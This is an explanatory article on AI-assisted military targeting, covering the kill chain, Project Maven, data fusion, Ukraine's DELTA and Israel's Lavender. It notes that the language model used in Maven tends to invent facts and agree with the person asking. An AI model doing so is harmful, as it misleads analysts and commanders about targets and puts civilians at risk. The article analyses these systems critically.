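# Algorithmic warfare and the gamification of combat: data fusion, semi-autonomous drones and the shrinking role of human operators

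## What algorithmic warfare means and how a strike is decided

Algorithmic warfare is the use of software, much of it machine learning, to find targets, choose between them and direct weapons. Its uses range from picking out vehicles in drone video for an analyst to review, to finishing a drone's attack after the pilot has lost the signal. Armed forces want the software mostly for speed. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *What is the kill chain*, puts the time from spotting a target to opening fire at 15 to 20 minutes or more when people coordinate everything by hand, and calls that delay effectively unacceptable. The main dispute is over how much human judgement is lost in gaining that speed, which is hard to assess without knowing what people did in a strike before this software was in use.

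### One strike, from first sighting to body count

On 17 September 2016, American, British, Australian and Danish forces carried out an air strike near Dayr az Zawr in Syria on what they took to be Islamic State fighters, but they almost certainly hit troops on the Syrian government's side. The mistakes were made under the older targeting process, seven months before the Pentagon founded Project Maven, the programme that brought machine learning into its targeting. Outsiders know roughly who did what because an American general investigated the strike.

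*JP 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual, divides such an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain.

Finding means noticing something that might be a target. Fixing means establishing what it is and exactly where it is, and tracking means following it from then on. Intelligence analysts do most of this. At Dayr az Zawr the work began two days before the attack, when sensors picked up a vehicle and analysts wrongly suspected that it carried Islamic State fighters, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mistaken Targeting, Communication Delays Caused Strike on Syrian Forces*. When they saw it meet other groups on friendly terms, they began to suspect those groups too. At least one analyst concluded before the attack that these people could not be Islamic State, but Stars and Stripes reported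 that this conclusion never reached the decision-makers.

The strike is decided in the step called "target", which involves the most people. Operations officers check that the target serves the commander's aims and fits the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when troops may use force. A military lawyer advises on those rules and on the law of war. Specialists called weaponeers match a munition to the target, trained staff estimate the harm to civilians nearby, and a commander approves or refuses the strike. Where civilians may die, the manual rules out deciding "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". At Dayr az Zawr, investigators found it was "unclear who had the responsibility/authority to decide" between studying the target for longer and striking it at once, as quoted by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm.

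The aircrew engages the target, but crew and controllers are supposed to keep checking its identity throughout. The coalition had telephoned the Russians beforehand, but according to *Human Error Blamed in Deadly US Strike on Syrian Troops* (2016), the officer on the call gave the location as nine kilometres south of the airfield instead of the planned nine kilometres south of the city. During the attack, a Russian official called the hotline to say that the aircraft were hitting Syrian soldiers, as Pellerin recounts in *US Air Forces Central Command Completes Dayr Az Zawr Investigation*.

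*US-led Coalition Blames Human Error in Strike on Syria-aligned Forces* (Babb, 2016) reports that investigators assessing the strike could confirm at least 15 dead but could not visit the site, while Russia claimed 62. Russia's count was about four times the investigators' minimum, a gap that matters for any argument based on the number of kills.

Both sides of the argument over AI can cite this case, but it can't settle the dispute. An advocate can say that good software would have shown the commander the dissenting analyst's view. A critic can answer that the trouble started with a wrong label that people further down the chain trusted, and that software passes on wrong labels faster.

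The chain began to shorten before AI. Armed drones over Yemen, Somalia and Pakistan carried the camera and the missile on one aircraft, so whoever watched a target could also fire at it (Newcastle University, 2026). According to the Joint Chiefs' manual, when the system that spots a target can also attack it, finding and fixing happen at nearly the same time, and coordination and approval take much less time.

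### Planned targets and targets found during battle

American doctrine separates deliberate targeting, for planned targets, from dynamic targeting, for targets that turn up or come within reach during an operation. Staff vet a planned target over days or weeks and put it on a list. They usually have to take a newly found target through the whole process within the current 24 hours, sometimes much faster. The same standards of evidence apply to both in principle, but according to the manual, staff may know a newly found target in less detail when they strike it.

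Some targets fall in between. The manual's "on-call" category covers targets that staff prepare in advance and strike whenever they locate them. Its account of an attack in Afghanistan's Sami Ghar mountains in 2003 seems to fit. The task force chose a target and studied its behaviour until it found a pattern to exploit. Radio broadcasts told civilians to avoid activities in the area. When the target appeared outside a remote village on the night of 16 September, staff estimated the likely collateral damage, and an AC-130 gunship then attacked and killed eight people, all counted as enemy. The account comes from an American artillery magazine, so the favourable outcome it reports deserves some caution, but it shows how preparation can allow time to study a target and warn civilians.

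At Dayr az Zawr, the planners began a deliberate strike and switched to a dynamic one when the vehicle met the other groups. Air Force Times' *Investigation* (2016) explains that this mixture was worse than either method alone because it lacked the safeguards of both. Deliberate targeting gives people time to doubt, while dynamic targeting allows less time and so relies more on testing other explanations on the spot. The planners, in the investigator's words, did "not fully and critically second-guess their conclusions". The U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S Air Forces Central Command completes Dayr Az Zawr investigation* (2016) still called the misidentification reasonable, given what people knew and the compressed timeline.

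The decision to strike a newly found target can take hours. In Kabul on 29 August 2021, an American strike cell followed a white Toyota for about eight hours before firing on it. The attack killed ten civilians, seven of them children, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The driver worked for an aid group. Analysts had feared that the heavy objects he loaded were bomb parts, but they later appeared to be water jugs, as Coffee or Die's *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reported. Over those eight hours, the cell mostly interpreted what it saw as support for what it already believed.

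Whether a target is planned or newly found affects how much time people have to check a program's output. A program that proposes planned targets can save analysts weeks and still leave a commander days to check the result. With a newly found target, the person approving the strike must decide before the enemy's next move, and may have only the minutes that the program saved. A program's good record with one kind of target is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform with the other.

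### Where the term comes from

Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense until 2017, popularized the phrase "algorithmic warfare". He was a leading figure in the "third offset strategy", a plan to keep America's military edge over China and Russia through AI and autonomous machines. In *Algorithmic Warfare And Human-Machine Collaborative Battle Networks*, Work describes algorithmic warfare as the next step for networks that link sensors, command posts and weapons. The hope was to operate faster than any opponent. The essay already describes decision aids that draw up courses of action for a commander to consider.

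The team Work set up on 26 April 2017 had a more modest purpose. Drones were sending back more video than analysts could watch, according to Breaking Defense's *DSD Work Unleashes AI on Intel Data* (2017). The U.S. Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017) directed the team to label data, build programs that detect and classify objects in the footage, and fit them into existing systems in 90-day sprints. These programs were to be used first in the campaign against Islamic State. The memo does not mention weapons. The team began with six members, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and the Pentagon said its immediate focus was on 38 classes of objects. Layton's *Algorithmic Warfare* (2018), a study for the Australian air force, traces the current use of the term "algorithmic warfare" to this project.

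Google, an early technology partner in Project Maven, pulled out in 2018 after protests over its part in AI targeting, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, replaced it (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*). Palantir built the Maven Smart System, now the US military's main software for merging data and managing targets.

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The command is still a proposal, and National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* gives October 2027 as the deadline for a path towards establishing it.

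### How much the person decides

Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons get mixed up in this debate, but a force can use either without the other. A decision-support system such as the Maven Smart System ranks or recommends options, including targets, and leaves the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon acts on its own after launch.

The usual definitions for weapons come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which the White House told the Pentagon in 2026 to review and update. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, though it may steer itself to them. A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person can stop in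 time.

Outside the Pentagon, people describe human control of a weapon as in, on or out of the loop. A human in the loop must approve each attack, a human on the loop can only supervise and stop it, and a human out of the loop has no part in it after launch. Ukraine's defence ministry says it keeps humans in the loop. American policy doesn't require this, though many people believe it does, as Horowitz (2025), who oversaw the policy at the Pentagon, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The policy directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons.

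The labels sound like measurements of how much a person decides, but they are poor ones.

In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human watchers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said that they were farm labourers on their way home; the US military rejected his claim. There was a human in the loop, since a person made the decision, but Shabibi's account suggests that nobody would have considered attacking the vehicle if the software had not detected it. Heidy Khlaaf, presenting the AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, adds that people tend to accept such recommendations without corroborating them.

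The label "on the loop" can instead understate how much the operator decides. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop because the drone can run a whole mission while a person watches. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each target, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The operator keeps that role at least as long as the user follows this procedure.

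Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, detects and attacks only radar transmitters, and it does so by itself, which puts the human out of the loop. But whoever launches it has chosen the time and the place. That choice may determine almost entirely what the drone hits on an empty stretch of front, but it would determine much less over a city with a civilian airport, whose radar the drone could also attack.

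Even the official boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is unclear. Under the directive, an operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a target group, but not a model of tank. Just Security's article describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent against such a formation, which scatters before the drones arrive 20 minutes later. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that might have belonged to the formation. It also counts some missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that the crews' procedures maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen targets. The label therefore depends as much on how people use the missile as on how it works. Asking who chose a target, on what evidence, and how long they had to reject it is usually more informative than the label.

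### Three meanings of "like a game"

People who compare modern war to a game may mean any of three things, and an argument about one rarely applies to the others.

Some people use the term to mean fighting through a screen and a controller. The pilot of an FPV (first-person-view) drone sees through its camera and steers it by hand from a distance. Remote attack is meant to keep crews out of danger, a benefit that The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* mentions. The worry is that killing becomes too easy when the operator sees the victim only as an image on a screen.

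Others mean gamification in the strict sense, the use of game elements, here a score with rewards, in an activity that is not a game. The leading case is Ukraine's ePoints, which units earn for verified results and spend on equipment. *Gamified War in Ukraine* (Al-Majdalani, 2026) describes the hope that new equipment will reach good units quickly and with less bureaucracy, and the worry about Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people are rewarded for raising it.

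Military planners tend to use "algorithmic warfare" in an older sense, to mean planning as a search for the best move. AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go by playing people and then itself, beat the world champion, and Layton reports that its success seems to have impressed Chinese military thinkers. American forces already use AI to generate variations on exercise scenarios at great speed, according to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*. The hope is to find a better plan before the opponent does, but Go has fixed rules and an agreed way to tell who won, and a war may have neither.

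## How software combines battlefield data and proposes targets

A commander has to work out what is on the battlefield from reports that arrive late, cover different patches of ground and sometimes contradict each other. Data fusion means combining these reports into one estimate of what is where. Military staffs did this with maps, pins and telephones before they had computers, and decision-support software goes back to the 1970s (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, *Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). Early versions followed rules that experts wrote by hand. Newer ones learn from examples, which helps them recognise a tank in a photograph but makes it harder to find out why they labelled it a tank.

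### From scattered reports to a proposed target

Suppose an army is looking for a lorry that carries a rocket launcher. A satellite photographed a likely match this morning, a drone is filming a road nearby, and a listening post has picked up a military radio in the same area. Armed forces keep the details of their software secret, but any program that combines such reports to propose a target has to complete roughly seven steps.

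The software has to take in the sensor feeds and convert them to a common format. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that many sensors use their manufacturers' own data formats. A feed can also fail without anyone noticing. If a drone searching a road for a lorry turns back early, the map shows no lorry on the last stretch, just as it would if the drone had searched there and found nothing.

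The software then matches all the reports to the same clock and map. A lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour may be ten kilometres from where a ten-minute-old photograph shows it. Sensor positions also contain errors, and combining them helps only if those errors are unrelated. Averaging two independent positions, each typically off by 10 metres, cuts the typical error to about 7 metres. If the whole error comes from a misaligned map that both sensors use, the average is still 10 metres off, but the software may report an error of 7 metres. The officer who measured from the airfield instead of the city before the Dayr az Zawr strike made a simple alignment error.

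Association means working out which reports concern the same object. Software usually compares the distance between two sightings with the expected error and with how far the object could have travelled, then checks features such as size and colour. It can attribute a launcher's radio signal to a farmer's lorry if it makes a wrong match, and it counts one launcher as two if it misses a correct match.

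Tracking means following the object from one sighting to the next. A typical program predicts where the lorry should be and takes the detection closest to that point. When the lorry passes under trees or through a busy junction, the closest detection may be a different lorry, and the program then attaches the first lorry's history to it. A program can also miss an object it has just detected. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who drew on more than 200 interviews for a 2026 book about Project Maven, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that this happened with the project's first programs in Somalia. They analysed each frame of video separately, so they would detect an object in one frame and miss it in the next. The markings flickered on and off, and the analysts soon stopped using them.

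In classification, the software gives the object a label such as "rocket launcher", usually with a score. Someone has to set the score above which it alerts an analyst. With a lower threshold, the software misses fewer launchers but flags more farm lorries. The score isn't necessarily the probability that the label is right, and labels scored at 0.9 can turn out right only six times in ten. The team in Somalia also had to choose whether to mark a person on the screen with a box or a solid blob, which could hide whether the person was carrying a weapon.

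The software ranks candidate targets by urgency, value or other criteria commanders have chosen. Targets that are easy to find can crowd out more important ones. In RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, Layton argues that this happened on Israel's target lists in Gaza, where foot soldiers came to outnumber the senior commanders who mattered more but took longer to locate.

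In the last step, the software matches the target to a weapon by comparing aircraft, missiles and guns on distance, fuel and time to strike. This requires good data about friendly forces. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the war with Iran had shown a need for better information on munitions stocks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

Early mistakes carry through to the end. If a farm lorry is misidentified as a launcher, choosing the best missile for the strike doesn't correct the error. If each of the seven steps went right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all seven would go right in about 70% of cases. People can catch some of the errors, but mostly when something on the display gives them a reason to look.

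### When two reports are worth only one

Agreement between reports is the usual reason to trust a fused picture. Bayes' rule shows how much trust it deserves. In its simplest form, the rule is:

odds after a report = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the report would be if the building were military than if it were civilian. Suppose 1 building in 100 in a district is military, so the starting odds are 1 to 99. A drone analyst then reports a kind of activity that occurs at 80% of military buildings and 4% of civilian ones. The ratio is 20, so the odds rise to 20 to 99, which is about a 17% probability that the building is military.

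The probability is low despite the strong evidence because civilian buildings far outnumber military ones. Of 10,000 buildings, 100 are military and 9,900 are civilian. The activity would appear at 80 of the military buildings and 396 of the civilian ones.

An intelligence summary then arrives that also calls the building military. If its author worked from separate evidence of the same strength, the odds rise by another factor of 20, to 400 to 99, a probability of about 80%. If the author reworded the drone analyst's report, the summary would read the same whether the building was military or civilian, so its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 17%.

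| Evidence | Odds that the building is military | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| Drone report alone | 20 to 99 | about 17% |
| Drone report and a summary that copies it | 20 to 99 | about 17% |
| Drone report and a summary with a little evidence of its own (ratio of 3) | 60 to 99 | about 38% |
| Drone report and a fully independent summary | 400 to 99 | about 80% |

The independence of two reports depends on whether their authors would have made the same mistake. Two analysts who watch the same video in separate rooms are not fully independent, because they could easily both mistake a water jug for a bomb part. The starting odds also matter. In a front-line village that most civilians have left, they might be 1 to 9, and the drone report alone would then raise the probability to 69%.

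The 17% building and the 80% building can look identical on a fused map, each shown as one icon with two supporting reports. To tell them apart, the software would have to store each report's sources, and the people writing the reports would have to record them. The software can also give less weight to reports that may share a source, but it then undervalues reports that are in fact independent. Either fix undercuts the appeal of a fused display, which replaces many reports with one clear picture.

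Old information causes a similar problem. A database can list a barracks, with coordinates precise to the metre, long after it has closed. If 5% of listed sites changed use each year, only about 60% of the entries would still be right after ten years, but every icon would look the same as on the day someone entered it. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that the school an American missile struck in Minab, Iran, in 2026 had stood inside a military compound until a wall built between 2013 and 2016 separated the two. A display can show the age of each entry or make old entries expire, but someone has to decide that this is worth the extra clutter and work.

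### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System covers most of the seven steps in one program. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected it to 179 data sources in 2024 (CSIS, citing Manson). The number has since grown. The feeds include drone video, satellite images, troop records and supply data (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access across its enterprise*). Officials say the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

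Computer-vision programs draw a yellow box around a possible target in live video or a satellite image. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects the box to add the detection to a workflow. The software compares the weapons available nearby, and the user picks one and can order the strike. Sensors then show the result. Stanley described the start of the process as "left click, right click, left click" (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026). Before Maven, he said, people moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

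A demonstration shows the software at its best. A former senior defence official described this one to DefenseScoop as an "extended Palantir commercial" and complained that it misled viewers into thinking AI was running the war with Iran.

Maven is also becoming a permanent Pentagon programme. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make it a "program of record", an approved programme with its own budget line, by the end of September, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026). The Pentagon doesn't appear to have said publicly whether it met the deadline. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, a Pentagon official said in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). A licence covering the whole Marine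 Corps took effect on 1 October. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management system.

In the memo, Feinberg promises rigorous testing and clear accountability. The former official also saw a risk that, with the new status, the Pentagon could move from using software to propose targets for people to review to doing the targeting itself on the software.

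### What the language model does

The language model inside Maven has been Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. Palantir connects it to Maven's data through software called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Claude is mainly used to scan and summarise relevant documents. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, also describes tools that let users ask questions about documents they have uploaded or work with interactive assistants.

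Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven, told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the computer-vision programs. They can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. The models speed up the steps from a detection to a decision, but in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that they don't find the targets in the imagery.

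The distinction is real, but it offers less protection than it might seem to. Without finding a target itself, a model can change how sure a reader is about one, for example by leaving the date of a ten-year-old report out of a summary or by describing one report twice in different words. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the military knows such models tend to invent facts and agree with the person asking, and that it does not yet have good enough fixes.

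According to GZERO Media, Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. CSIS also reports a fivefold gain in targeting speed, citing an unnamed official. Both accounts go back to Manson, and possibly to the same official, so together they deserve little more weight than one. The figure also measures only how many targets are processed, not the error rate.

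A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has made Claude's future in Maven uncertain. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said in March 2026 that the company's products would probably work with other language models too.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The most striking evidence for Maven's efficiency is a comparison of staff numbers in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Emelia Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. The study follows the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the Maven Smart System through Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that start with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. In a later Scarlet Dragon exercise, rocket-launcher crews received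 targeting data through Maven while they practised deploying from a transport aircraft, according to the US Department of Defense.

Probasco reports that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its cell, matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq War. The Iraq cell had more than 2,000 staff and is widely regarded as the most efficient in US military history.

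This is a hundredfold difference in headcount, and even a tenfold difference would be impressive. But the study's comparison doesn't include the number of targets, the time per target or the share of correct identifications. It also compares an exercise with practice targets to a war, in which the enemy hides and civilians are present. The 20 people do not include those who built the software, for which at least 21 companies supplied staff or products. The finding is good evidence that software can take over most of the fetching, forwarding and form-filling in targeting, but little evidence that 20 people with Maven identify targets as reliably as the 2,000 did.

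In an interview that CSIS quotes, Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven in its early years, recalled that people used to spend 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. If this is even roughly right, software could let the same staff study each target far more closely. An army can also use the saved time to consider more targets. Army leaders told Probasco's team that they wanted to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds, or 72 seconds per decision if 20 people divided the work evenly.

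### How often the software is right

In the most quoted tests of its accuracy, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps managed 84%. These figures date from 2024 at the latest, but International Business Times Australia's *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War* (2026) repeated them without a date, as if they described the software in use over Iran.

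They are also hard to interpret. "60% correct" could mean that the software found 60% of the tanks, or that 60% of the things it called tanks were tanks. Suppose 100 of 10,000 vehicles in an area are tanks, and a program finds 60 of them but also flags 1% of the other vehicles as tanks. It will flag 60 tanks and 99 other vehicles, so only 38% of the vehicles it flags will be tanks.

A program's accuracy depends heavily on where it is used. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that programs with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan had a 30% success rate in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, snow and Russian tanks with blown-off turrets caused errors. Training a single program could take 10,000 accurately labeled images. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that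 Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time.

Developers can sometimes repair such failures quickly. Manson told Bateman that in the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion, the Americans gathered more satellite images and had the programs retrained overnight on images of the long line of tanks heading for Kyiv. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises also noticed that a program did worse when the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. An accuracy figure can therefore go out of date, since retraining may raise accuracy within days and a move to a new country may lower it again.

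Newer figures are scarce. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took charge of Maven's computer-vision models, lists accuracy that would "meet or exceed" human performance as an objective in its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. As of 2025, the agency had accredited two models under new evaluation criteria, one of them from its own Maven programme, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. Neither statement seems to have included a public score. CSIS writes that Maven has by all accounts improved dramatically since 2024, and given the general progress in computer vision, today's models are very likely better than 60%. Outsiders can't tell by how much, or whether the gain holds in places not covered by their training data.

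### DELTA, Ukraine's shared map

Ukraine's DELTA grew out of a more basic need to show everyone on the same side the same map. Aerorozvidka, a Ukrainian military-technology group, first developed it in 2015. According to *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026), it combines drone video, satellite feeds, data from other sensors and updates from front-line troops. By August 2025, Ukraine had formally introduced it at all levels of its defence forces. An artillery crew with access to the map can see what a drone unit has found without a chain of telephone calls, but a wrong marker reaches everyone just as fast.

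Civilians have also reported sightings of Russian troops and vehicles through eVorog ("e-enemy"), a chatbot the Ukrainian government opened in March 2022. A villager may notice a column that no drone is watching. But when several villagers report the same column from different places, careless association of their reports can make it appear as several columns. People repeating a single rumour from a messaging channel can also be mistaken for separate witnesses. Ukraine has said little in public about how its forces sort such tips before they reach a common map.

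Troops upload video of their strikes to DELTA. These videos provide evidence for Ukraine's points scheme and help train recognition software. The team behind DELTA has built an archive of about five million labelled battlefield images, most of them from DELTA, and its detection system analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month. This partly solves the problem that Maven had in Ukraine, because the training images show the snow, mud and wrecked vehicles found there. But the strike videos have their own bias, because they show what crews found and chose to attack, with far fewer examples of what crews overlooked or rightly left alone.

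### What a force gains from fusion

Often no analyst is available to look at a picture, and then the comparison between Maven's 60% and the analysts' 84% doesn't apply. A technology chief at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Keeping up with that one company would take about 31,000 analysts. Even a mediocre program is an improvement for images that nobody would otherwise see, provided that people check what it flags before anyone acts on it. With help from computer vision, analysts went through 40% more imagery in a year, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*.

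Software can also detect things that trained people miss. During a live American raid in Somalia, a Maven program picked out someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. A hidden gunman could have killed the soldiers on the ground, and the episode began to win over even sceptical supporters of the project.

Some useful checks are too large for any human team. When American forces in Afghanistan began using Palantir's earlier software in 2011, they learned from it that they had raided one location at least 20 times, as Kraus recounts. Each raid had its own records, and presumably nobody had compared them. Software could also compare every entry on a target list with the latest satellite image, and search public records for schools and clinics at the same address. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat* (2026), from an American think tank that promotes the use of AI in defence,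 argues that software for detecting change over wide areas is ready and that American agencies are too slow to adopt it. Albergotti makes a similar point about Minab, where an internet search could have turned up the school. Automated checks are probably the best answer to outdated entries, but they only help if a force runs them on every entry. In the process Albergotti describes, reviewers would normally ask for a computer comparison of images only after noticing something odd.

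Better detection might have helped save the ten civilians killed in the Kabul strike of 2021, since a child was visible two minutes before the strike. But the analysts' main error was misinterpreting what they saw, and they could still have suspected a bomb if a program had correctly labelled the objects in the car as containers. Supporters of such software sometimes claim more for it. After the strike, a member of the Maven team wrote that the civilians would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed AI for drone video.

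The case for faster defence rests mainly on Ukraine. Russian forces north of Kyiv outnumbered the Ukrainians 12 to one in early 2022 and still lost, and Layton argues that decision-support software has cancelled out part of Russia's advantage in numbers. Averre calls DELTA invaluable in the defence of the capital. The reasoning is sound, because a small army with few guns gains a lot from knowing exactly where the enemy is, provided it finds out before the enemy moves. DELTA's contribution to the victory is harder to judge. Layton himself says the system came into wider use only in 2023, and the Russian columns also suffered from poor planning, poor supply and determined Ukrainian resistance.

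By May 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps was regularly using Maven, an American software system, to find Russian positions. It passed them to Ukraine as "points of interest", a term it chose to avoid calling them targets. It sent 70 on some days and a record 267 on one day. Manson reports that Ukraine sometimes attacked within seconds of an American detection. There are no public figures for how many of the points were correct or how many Ukraine struck.

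## What the person who approves a strike can check

The person who approves a strike usually sees only a labelled icon on a map, perhaps a score and a picture, a list of supporting reports, a proposed weapon and an estimate of civilian harm. They can check that the file is complete and that the estimate is under the permitted limit, but they can't check whether the label is correct, because the evidence for it is in video, intercepted calls and old reports that an analyst or a program has already condensed.

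The reviewer needs a recent image or a public register to catch an outdated database entry, and has to open two reports and trace them back to notice that they share a source. If the case rests on a militant's phone and he has given it to his brother, the voice on the line may be the only sign that the user has changed. For each of these checks, the reviewer needs evidence from outside the proposal, time to get it, and enough authority to reject the proposal.

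Reviewers can also fail to use the evidence they have. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET study by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), divides the resulting errors into commission and omission. An officer who approves a strike on a farm lorry because a program labelled it a launcher makes an error of commission, and one who overlooks an ambulance beside the target because no alert went off makes an error of omission. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

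### A thousand targets in a day

In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, the Maven Smart System helped strike more than 1,000 targets, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reports that information reached senior American commanders in minutes, rather than the hours or days it used to take.

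A rate of 1,000 targets a day is one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams split the targets and worked around the clock, each team would have about 29 minutes per target. That might be enough to look at a new satellite image and read the main reports. If a thorough check takes two hours, 20 teams can finish 240 targets a day, and checking all 1,000 would take 84 teams.

Now suppose that 10% of the 1,000 proposals are wrong and that reviewers approve all the correct ones.

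| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 2.2% |
| 50% | 50 | 5.3% |
| 20% | 80 | 8.2% |

With 100 proposals a day instead, the same 20 teams would have almost five hours for each. Ten proposals would be wrong, and if reviewers caught 80% of those, they would approve two. With 1,000 proposals, 100 would be wrong, and if the rush cut the catch rate to 20%, reviewers would approve 80 of them. Mistaken approvals would therefore rise 40-fold when the number of proposals rose tenfold.

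These sums show the pressure on reviewers but don't describe what happened in Iran. The opening strikes of a planned campaign come largely from prepared lists, so staff will have vetted many of the Iranian targets before the war, and may have spent weeks on some. For a target like that, the reviewer's job on the day is mainly to check that nothing has changed, which could have mattered at the school in Minab.

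More checking also uses up the time the software saves. The Israeli program Habsora suggests buildings to strike. RUSI argued that commanders would probably want several human sources to confirm a proposal, which would occupy many of the analysts the program was supposed to free.

### Lavender

The best-documented dispute over what reviewers checked concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said they had worked with AI targeting in that war.

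By their account, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Developers trained it on data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then searched Israel's surveillance data on most of the territory's 2.3 million people for the same characteristics. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and gives examples of such characteristics: being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or changing phones every few months.

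A person whose rating passed a threshold became a potential target. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people, most of them supposed junior members. About two weeks into the war, the sources said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found that 90% had a link to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

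If 10% of 37,000 markings were wrong, 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked, but the real number could be well above or below this. In a sample of 300, chance alone could move the result by three or four percentage points, which is tolerable. The definition of an error matters more, because a checker who counts police officers as Hamas will record those markings as correct. One source said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants, and the software sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name.

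The threshold also moved. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". Suppose 20,000 people are above the original threshold and 10% of them, or 2,000, are wrongly marked. If lowering it adds 5,000 people with weaker ratings, and 40% of those, another 2,000, are wrongly marked, the list grows by a quarter and the number of mistakes doubles. The officers still have a sample in which 90% of people were correctly marked.

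B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, mainly listening to the voice on the phone to make sure it was a man's, since the armed groups have no women. He said he had "zero added value as a human". The check would catch a phone a militant had given to his wife but not one he had given to his son or brother, and B. said such hand-overs to other men caused most of Lavender's mistakes.

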